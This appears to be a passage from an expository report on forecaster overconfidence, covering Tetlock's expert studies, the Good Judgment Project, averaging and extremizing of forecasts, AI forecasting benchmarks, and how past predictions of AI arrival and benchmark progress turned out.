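| Unlikely things happen | "I never said it was impossible" | They happen about as often as he says |

The two examples about Iraq paraphrase arguments that Tetlock describes in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter. He wrote it in 2004, when supporters of the invasion were explaining why nobody had found weapons of mass destruction.

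"It almost happened" was among the most popular defenses. Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point, so an expert who had predicted that Canada would break up had some reason to use it. But experts used it only in their own favor. An expert who had correctly predicted that Canada would stay together had come just as close to being wrong, but few people volunteer that. In a 1998 paper on these defenses, Tetlock found that experts who relied on them kept their confidence after a failed forecast, while the others lost some.

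Forecasters often say "only the timing was off" when a prediction about technology fails, since the machine could still arrive later. Sometimes they turn out to be right about everything but the date. An expert who thought in 1988 that North Korea was almost certain to test a nuclear weapon within ten years was wrong, but North Korea did test one in 2006. An arrival forecast, however, is entirely about the date, so a forecaster who says that only the timing was off is admitting that his range of dates was too narrow or in the wrong place.

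Waiting is also evidence about whether the event will happen at all. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a country will break up within ten years, is equally sure of every year in that period, and gives a 10% chance that it will never break up. After eight quiet years, a breakup in the last two has a probability of

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 64%

and after nine quiet years, a breakup in the final year has a probability of 47%. An expert who still feels 90% sure has ignored nine years of evidence. He could keep more of his confidence if he had also thought a later breakup possible, but then he should have said so at the start.

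### Objections to the questions and the scores

Bryan Caplan, an economist who usually sides with experts against public opinion, admired the book but argued on Econlib (2005) that its questions were a severely selected sample. He later wrote in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, on Bet On It, that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock left out questions that nearly every expert would get right, such as whether the United States would hold its next presidential election. His three answer options also made it easier to do well by giving each a probability of one third. If growth varies around its latest value in a normal distribution with the standard deviation described above, it stays in the "no change" band 38% of the time and lands above or below it 31% of the time each, so equal probabilities are close to the base rates.

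Caplan is right about the chimpanzee, and his point is a good reason not to compare experts with random guessing. Collins suggests a simple extrapolation of recent trends as the comparison instead, and experts did worse than that too. The choice of hard questions probably made the experts look more overconfident than they would on a broader set, because of the hard-easy effect. But difficulty doesn't excuse experts for being wrong a quarter of the time about things they called certain, and predicting when AGI will arrive is at least as hard as most of Tetlock's questions.

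Tetlock accepts that his questions were not a random sample, but he and his colleagues reply that nobody knows how to define the full set of questions to sample from. They propose that opposing camps take turns choosing difficult but fair questions for each other, so that the biases offset.

Other critics thought that standard questions and scoring rules were unfair to experts who didn't think in probabilities. An expert who says there is a 70% chance of a coup may only mean that the government is weak and its generals are ambitious. Tetlock and his colleagues largely concede this. They write that researchers can ask for a probability, but people may find it more natural to report a hunch about what is driving events, and such a hunch has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 1.

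Tetlock's main reply in the book is that misunderstandings about particular questions should cancel out over a very large number of forecasts. This works for random misunderstandings but not for a habit that all experts share, such as exaggerating dangers so that people notice them. He therefore also rescored the forecasts in ways that favored the experts who had complained, for example by giving partial credit for near misses and allowing for experts who preferred false alarms to missed disasters. These adjustments reduced the foxes' lead over the hedgehogs, but only very generous ones eliminated it.

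### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Most of the forecasts in the book covered no more than five years. However, Tetlock also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score all their answers. He gave the exercise little attention at the time because he did not expect anyone to show skill at forecasting 25 years ahead. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

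Tetlock's forecasters answered two kinds of question. The first was whether countries such as Pakistan, Iran, Brazil and Sweden would declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon. The second, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, was whether particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. They counted forecasters as specialists if the subject was central to their professional work.

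The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. "Base rate" is the score of someone who knew how many of the countries or borders would change, but not which ones.

| Question | Years ahead | Share that changed | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
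| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly did better than non-specialists. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to countries that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. In forecasts about borders, specialists had no advantage, however far ahead the forecasts looked.

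The scores get worse with time partly because more events have time to happen, which also makes the base rate harder to beat. The skill score used for weather forecasts allows for this. Based on the rounded figures in the table, the nuclear specialists improved on the base rate by about 67% at ten years and 50% at 25 years, and the non-specialists by about 33% and 20%. On borders, both groups' skill fell from about 36% to 12%. Forecasters therefore still had some skill at 25 years on both topics, but they had lost most of it on borders.

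These forecasters were also less overconfident than those in the main study. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was about five percentage points, and the nuclear specialists' advantage lay mostly in resolution. But 65% of the forecasts were zero, many of them for countries that were never likely to build a bomb, and easy questions like these improve calibration. The non-specialists look worse on the forecasts that gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, which on Tetlock's scale means at least 60%. They made 83 such forecasts and were right 55% of the time, while the specialists made 66 and were right 77% of the time.

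Over 25 years, the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points on average but underestimated border changes by about three.

Knowledge may have helped more in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons than in predicting border changes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, and nobody has comparable rules for when borders move. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Specialists could watch known programs progress towards a weapon that other countries had already built, whereas people forecasting AGI have to estimate when something will be built for the first time.

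The nuclear result also rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and they appear several times in the data because Tetlock asked about them in different years and over different periods. The specialists still led when he and his colleagues looked only at the difficult countries, and when they counted Iran as having built a bomb. Those checks answer the objection that the specialists won on easy questions, but the sample is still small.

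The follow-up also provides a partial test of whether people were thinking in probabilities. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance over five years should give 41% over 25 years. People raised their figures for longer periods, by an average of four percentage points between five and ten years and another eight between ten and 25. But most of those who started at 10% or more raised them by less than a constant risk implies, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear specialists came closest to the implied figures. Someone who thinks about AGI in the same way may give a sensible probability for the next five years but too low a probability for the next 25.

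In 1997 Tetlock also asked about a single event, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-specialists gave it 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-specialists. Either way, the scores would have been weak evidence of who had judged the danger better.

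## What reduces overconfidence

### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of ways to improve forecasts began in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university teams compete at forecasting world events. IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before 2012, and compared the teams' daily probabilities using Brier scores. One team, the Good Judgment Project, included Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017).

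The project's researchers also ran experiments on its volunteers, most of whom had postgraduate training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticized one another's reasoning on a website, without having to meet.

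In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers of the first year, about the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. They called these people superforecasters. The table shows second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so someone who always says 50% scores 0.50 instead of the usual 0.25.

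| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training reduced the scores of people working alone by about 8% (lower scores are better). Working in a team reduced untrained people's scores by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last. Participants were randomly assigned, so the training and teamwork probably caused these improvements.

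The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because they weren't assigned at random. They were better forecasters to begin with, had better teammates, and worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating can't explain all their lead, though, since they were already well ahead in the first week.

Luck can't explain much of it either. People who come top partly through luck should fall back towards the average the next time, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters did not do so in either of two years. Working in elite teams might have improved their forecasts and hidden some decline. To test this, the researchers would have needed some top performers to work alone. Mellers and her coauthors conclude that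 superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created.

Forecasting skill was also surprisingly stable among ordinary participants. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 of them, found that the more accurate ones tended to be more open-minded and to have higher cognitive ability and more political knowledge.

### How overconfident the volunteers were

Moore and colleagues examined the calibration of 2,860 of the project's forecasters over three years, leaving out the superforecasters. The volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. On average, they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

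| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by making people less confident. It halved the overconfidence of people working alone, and the effect lasted the whole year. Teamwork helped mainly by making people right more often. Without training, it reduced overconfidence by a smaller amount, which could be due to chance.

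The untrained volunteers who worked alone were only about four points overconfident. Moore and colleagues compare this with an average of nine points in earlier research and twelve among the experts in Tetlock's book. Most of the difference between the volunteers and Tetlock's experts therefore has nothing to do with training or teams. The volunteers knew that their forecasts would be scored, saw their results on a leaderboard, had to give a probability for every possible outcome, and could revise their forecasts at any time. They had also chosen to spend hours a week on forecasting for very little money. Moore and colleagues can't say which of these factors mattered. Practice apparently made no difference, because the volunteers were well calibrated from the start and those with three years' experience did no better than newcomers.

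The volunteers were least reliable when they claimed to be certain. They did so in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts were right 84% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% when made in the last fifth.

Superforecasters were better calibrated than the trained teams, but they were still slightly overconfident. Much of their advantage came from better resolution.

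### Bias, information and noise

Forecasts can improve because people lose a bias, use more information, or become more consistent. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these effects in the tournament. In the model, bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in a forecaster's probabilities that correlates with the outcome, and noise is the rest.

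They explain the terms with a game in which forecasters give the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The Brier scores below follow from their example and use the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Has information: sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
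| Is biased: thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Is noisy: mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster's forecasts average 25%, so he has no bias. But two heads come up a quarter of the time whether he says 0% or 50%, so he would have done better to ignore what he saw. Nobody could tell him apart from the informed forecaster by looking only at their forecasts.

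Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and grouping top performers together all worked mainly by reducing noise. This was unexpected because the training was meant to correct biases. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The secret ingredients of superforecasting*, only teamwork reduced bias, while both teamwork and grouping top performers added information.

Some of the noise that training removed may have been ordinary overconfidence, which would fit Moore and colleagues' finding that training mainly lowered people's confidence. In this model, "bias" means leaning towards high or low probabilities. A forecaster whose high probabilities are too high and whose low ones are too low may not lean either way, so the model would count much of his error as noise. It measures noise as the variance of a forecaster's judgments minus their covariance with the outcome. For a forecaster with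 neither bias nor noise, the two are equal. If he doubled every judgment's distance from his average, the covariance would double but the variance would quadruple, and the model would count the difference as noise.

### Averaging

Another way to reduce noise is to average several people's forecasts, because their random errors partly cancel. Suppose three people give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast is 70%, with a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and the same relationship holds for any group:

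squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

A group's average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average, and it improves on them most when they disagree. But averaging doesn't remove errors they all share. If everyone's forecast for AGI is ten years too early, the average will be too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, including prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and made better use of information.

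When forecasters disagree about when AI will arrive, averaging their probabilities for each year produces a wider forecast that reflects the disagreement, but averaging their earliest and latest dates can hide it. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive in the 2030s and another is sure that it will arrive in the 2050s. If we average their probabilities for each year, each of those decades gets 50%. If we average their earliest and latest dates instead, we get the 2040s, which both of them ruled out.

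### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

An average of probabilities can be too cautious even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters each have a separate piece of evidence that raises its chance to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had both would put the odds at (7/3)² = 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%.

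Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the average closer to 0 or 1. One way is to raise the odds to a power greater than one:

extremized odds = (p ÷ (1 − p))^a

Here p is the average probability. In the example the right value of a is 2, but in practice analysts choose the value that would have worked best on past forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and extremized the result.

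*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Jonathan Baron and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason to move averaged forecasts away from 50%, one that doesn't depend on separate evidence. Someone who thinks an event is 98% likely can err by at most two points upwards but by many points downwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%.

Extremizing makes the combined forecast worse if the forecasters share the same evidence or are already overconfident. The table shows the correct probability when two people both say 70%. In this example, each person's evidence supports 70% if they are calibrated, but only 60% if they are overconfident.

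| | Separate evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasters | 84% | 70% |
| Overconfident forecasters | 69% | 60% |

Extremizing to 84% is right in only one of these four cases. When the forecasters have separate evidence but are overconfident, the two errors almost cancel, and the plain average of 70% is about right. When they are overconfident and share the same evidence, the plain average is ten points too high, and extremizing adds another 14 points.

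It would be hard to justify extremizing an average of AGI forecasts, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. People who forecast AGI read many of the same papers and look at the same trends, and they are probably overconfident as individuals. There are also no past arrivals of AGI from which to work out how far to move the average. The Canadian intelligence forecasts did benefit from being made more extreme, but researchers knew that only because they could compare more than a thousand of them with what had happened.

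### Better ways to ask for ranges

People give somewhat better ranges when asked for the low end and the high end separately, as Soll and Klayman found in their 2004 experiments. This may be because the two questions make people search their memory twice, once for reasons the value might be low and once for reasons it might be high.

The extra search helps only if people use everything they find for both ends of the range. Under the small-sample theory, a forecaster who remembers four cases when setting the low end and four different ones when setting the high end has a hit rate of 60%, the same as if she had used one set of four for both. The hit rate rises to 78% (7 ÷ 9) only if she uses all eight cases for both ends. Asking for each end separately can still leave people very overconfident, as it did with Alpert and Raiffa's students.

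*A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge, 2010) describes a method that greatly reduced overprecision in three experiments. The experimenters divided the whole range of possible values into intervals, asked people for the probability that the true value lay in each one, and calculated a range from those probabilities. People who had used the method also gave better ranges afterwards when asked for them directly.

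The method makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. Someone asked for a 90% range might say that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2045. If she has to fill in the following list, she may find that she can't honestly put zero in the last two rows:

| Arrival of AGI | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% |
| 2030–2039 | 40% |
| 2040–2049 | 25% |
| 2050–2069 | 15% |
| 2070 or later, or never | 10% |

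On these figures, the range from 2030 to 2045 holds only slightly more than half of her probability.

However, the way the list divides up the dates can influence the answers. A person with no idea when AI will arrive might give every row the same probability. On a list of six rows, that person would give an 83% chance of arrival before 2050 if five rows covered dates before then, but 17% if only one did. The method can therefore make forecasts less certain while also shifting them earlier or later. Giving different people different lists would show how large this effect is.

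Koriat and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence is to write down reasons against one's answer. This needs some care when the answer is a date, because someone who lists only reasons for delay will probably move her forecast later without widening it. To widen it, she needs both reasons why AGI might arrive before her earliest date and reasons why it might arrive after her latest.

### Feedback and whether it carries over

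Training with feedback reduces overconfidence, but often only on the kind of question people have practiced. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer hundreds of questions and showed them after each session how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Almost all the improvement came after the first session's feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Moore and colleagues add that the benefits of such training tended to fade.

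The benefits of the Good Judgment Project's training lasted longer and extended to questions on many subjects. But every question was about world events and had a fixed list of answers and a deadline, and the volunteers received scores throughout the year. The experiment doesn't show that the same training would help people give ranges or answer questions that stay open for decades.

Learning whether each answer was right is apparently not enough to reduce overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which neither this feedback nor proper scoring rules improved calibration. People need to know how often they are right when they say they are 90% sure, and measuring that for one person often takes 100 or more answers.

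The paper tests a possible shortcut, letting people see how confident an AI is. The researchers recruited 300 novices to judge the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures and learned the right answer after each one. They then practiced with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and took a test without it.

All the participants saw predictions from the same AI, but in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much less certain than its accuracy justified, because the researchers had trained it on human judgments. Another group saw corrected probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy. The remaining participants saw only whether the AI classified a cell as cancerous.

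Only the group that saw the original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration term of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Before the practice, about two-thirds of the cells that this group rated 90% likely to be cancerous actually were, according to the researchers' fitted curves. After the practice, about three-quarters were.

Correctly calibrated probabilities probably failed to help because the AI was so much better at the task than the participants. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be almost certain about most pictures. The participants were right only about 70% of the time, so copying the AI's confidence would have made them more overconfident. People who read forecasts by someone better informed may also become more overconfident if they adopt the expert's confidence without having the same knowledge.

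The group that improved did not become clearly better than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. Its members seem to have learned mainly to give less extreme answers. This caution could help in other subjects where people are overconfident, but it would hurt where they are already too cautious. The experiment didn't test either effect, because the final test used the same kind of picture as the practice.

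### AI forecasters

By mid-2026 the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as superforecasters on at least one major test. The Forecasting Research Institute runs this test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts of future events with those of superforecasters. Half of the comparison uses questions that a program generates from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the market questions.

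"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty that becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised other objections earlier in the year. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that when many AI systems take a test repeatedly, one will eventually do well by chance. Superforecasters on the test also couldn't work in teams or update their forecasts, both of which had helped them in the IARPA tournament. The company has a commercial interest in the answer,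 but its objections are reasonable. Cassi's result on market questions partly answers the objection about data, because those questions often require judgment about unusual events.

ForecastBench ranks systems by accuracy, which depends on both calibration and resolution, so the rankings don't show whether AI forecasters are overconfident. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that they are, at least about scientific progress. Their paper, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on questions drawn from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026.

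When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, the models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Accuracy that low does not justify any real confidence, and Wu and colleagues report that the models were highly overconfident. Giving the models more of the research available at the time helped, but did not solve the problem.

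All six models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months depending on the model. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the set includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. It contains the projects that succeeded early and omits those that are taking longer, so even an unbiased forecaster's predictions would look too late.

The two tests are hard to compare. Many of the systems on ForecastBench search for current information and combine several models' forecasts, whereas Wu and colleagues gave their six models no search tools in the main test. The questions in that test were also very specific, such as whether a certain kind of drug would strengthen morphine's effects in mice without certain side effects. But AGI would be a scientific advance too, so good scores on questions about elections or share prices give little reason to trust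 an AI's confidence about when AGI will arrive.

### The one-year limit

Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within about a year. IARPA wanted questions that could be answered in a reasonable time, and those Moore and colleagues studied stayed open for an average of 114 days. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) gives the tournament's horizons as a few weeks to several months.

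Forecasts in the tournament improved as each question's deadline approached. The superforecasters' score fell from 0.25 in a question's first week to 0.07 in its last, because by then they could see much of what was going to happen. People forecasting AI's arrival decades ahead don't have that information.

Overconfidence may also grow with the forecast's time horizon. Moore and colleagues note that Tetlock's experts were only about three points overconfident about short-term events outside their specialty, but more than 20 points overconfident about long-term events within it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, since the experts' knowledge of the subject also differed. Tetlock's 25-year forecasters were fairly well calibrated without any of these remedies, though many of their questions were easy.

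Scores, leaderboards and extremizing all require knowing how earlier forecasts turned out. Someone forecasting AGI without that information can still average several people's probabilities, assign a probability to each interval in a list, and look for reasons on both sides. They could also practice on shorter-term questions about AI, but nobody has shown that good calibration over four months carries over to twenty-year forecasts.

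## How forecasts of AI have turned out

Researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and some of the dates they named have passed without such machines arriving. Since 2021, forecasters have also predicted smaller steps that can be checked within a few years, such as AI systems' scores on particular tests. They mostly expected these steps later than they happened. People were usually too sure of both kinds of forecast.

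### The first arrival dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

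These forecasts were too early, but it is harder to measure how overconfident they were. Simon gave a deadline without a probability, and "a generation" has no exact length. Only the Life quotation contains a range, 1973 to 1978. Even if today's AI systems qualify, that range ended more than forty years too soon, so it was both too early and far too narrow.

Famous quotations are a poor sample, however, because people like to repeat the ones that look foolish.

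### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a much larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
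- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction summarized several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the only date was for something below or above human level, he used it unchanged.

This made the predictions comparable but discarded their width, so the data reveal little about how sure each forecaster was.

Experts' predictions of when AI would arrive often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be far off whenever it arrives. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This range accounted for 34% of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 39% of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the forecasters who made them had favored similar time spans. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions resembled both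 those of non-experts and past failures, and that everyone should be far less certain about when AI will arrive.

They also tested the suspicion that AI researchers expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

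Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column. Katja Grace identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The column recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others, depending on whether they had explained their reasoning each time.

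Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual field:

| Forecasters | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each contains few people. Those who worked on AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more about it, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

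The resemblance to past failures doesn't depend on the misread column, but it is weak evidence that the 2012 forecasts are wrong. "In twenty years" was wrong in 1965 but could still be right in 2012, because if every generation of forecasters says twenty years, one of them will eventually be right.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and entries that were not really about general AI, which left 65 predictions. Predictions from before and after 2000 place AI similarly far ahead, except for the six from before 1980. The median for the whole set is 30 years, and all six predicted less than that, which has a 1.6% probability of happening by chance (one half to the sixth power). The seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 had a median date of 1988.

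AI Impacts also compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. People with exciting views are more likely to publish them, while surveys also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Public statements will therefore tend to give earlier dates than the field as a whole expects.

In a second study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined several well-known predictions in detail. They again found experts overconfident, and judged models more reliable than expert opinion.

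### Why failed arrival dates are always early

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be shown to be wrong only if it was too early. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take until 2200 may be very wrong, but nobody can show it yet. A list of failed forecasts would therefore contain only dates that were too early, even if most forecasters had been too pessimistic.

We can tell whether AI researchers tend to predict too early or too late only from events that have already happened, such as a computer beating the world chess champion in 1997. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when this would happen. According to figures MIRI cites in a review of AI forecasting, one participant named the right year and thirteen named years that were two to five years too early. Another 28 named later years, eleven of them 2010 or later, and one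 said it would never happen. So two-thirds of these specialists were too pessimistic. Kurzweil extended the trend in chess programs' playing strength and got almost exactly the right year.

Not all early opinion about human-level AI was too optimistic. In a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, the most common answer was that computers would need more than 50 years to reach adult human intelligence. MIRI considers the survey's sample more representative than those of later surveys. The answer has proved correct, but it was a safe one because it covered every date after 2023.

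### Experts' dates for smaller steps

The AI Impacts surveys ask about dozens of milestones besides human-level AI, and AI has now reached some of them. The blogger Scott Alexander checked the first two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. By Alexander's count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The only outcome outside their 90% ranges was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Judging when AI has reached a milestone is subjective, but on this count the 2016 forecasts were not systematically too early or too late, and their ranges were not too narrow.

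The 2022 survey asked a mostly new group the same questions, and their forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast date and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

The score of nine to nothing exaggerates how much the experts leaned toward late dates. The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so when Alexander graded the survey, no milestone could yet have missed its date. But the eight big surprises are still evidence against the experts' calibration. If their dates had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have happened that early.

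Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the experts' median date for that milestone was 2027. They may have assumed that a question about something already achieved must refer to something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey. The experts had expected those milestones to take between four and ten years.

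Alexander suggests that the experts answered "five to ten years" whenever they were asked about a task that sounded moderately hard. If they had done this consistently, their dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved. The median change was three years, halfway between. The same habit can look accurate in 2016 and inaccurate in 2022, so the good result of the first survey may have been partly luck.

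The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, so their forecasts had very little resolution.

### Scores on MATH and MMLU

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. Benchmarks suit forecasters because the result is a number anyone can check. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate probabilities, of the best score on each of four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

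MATH consists of competition mathematics problems. The best system solved 6.9% of them in 2021. The forecasters expected that figure to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool the system.

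Both the MATH and MMLU results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. This may be partly because the forecasting website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was about a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, worked without that limit and was paid well. It gave AI about a 25% chance of scoring above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, and AI reached that score in 2022.

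Researchers announced the 50.3% score on MATH on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The result shows that forecasters' ranges left too little room for a sudden jump, but one benchmark on one date can't establish whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate progress.

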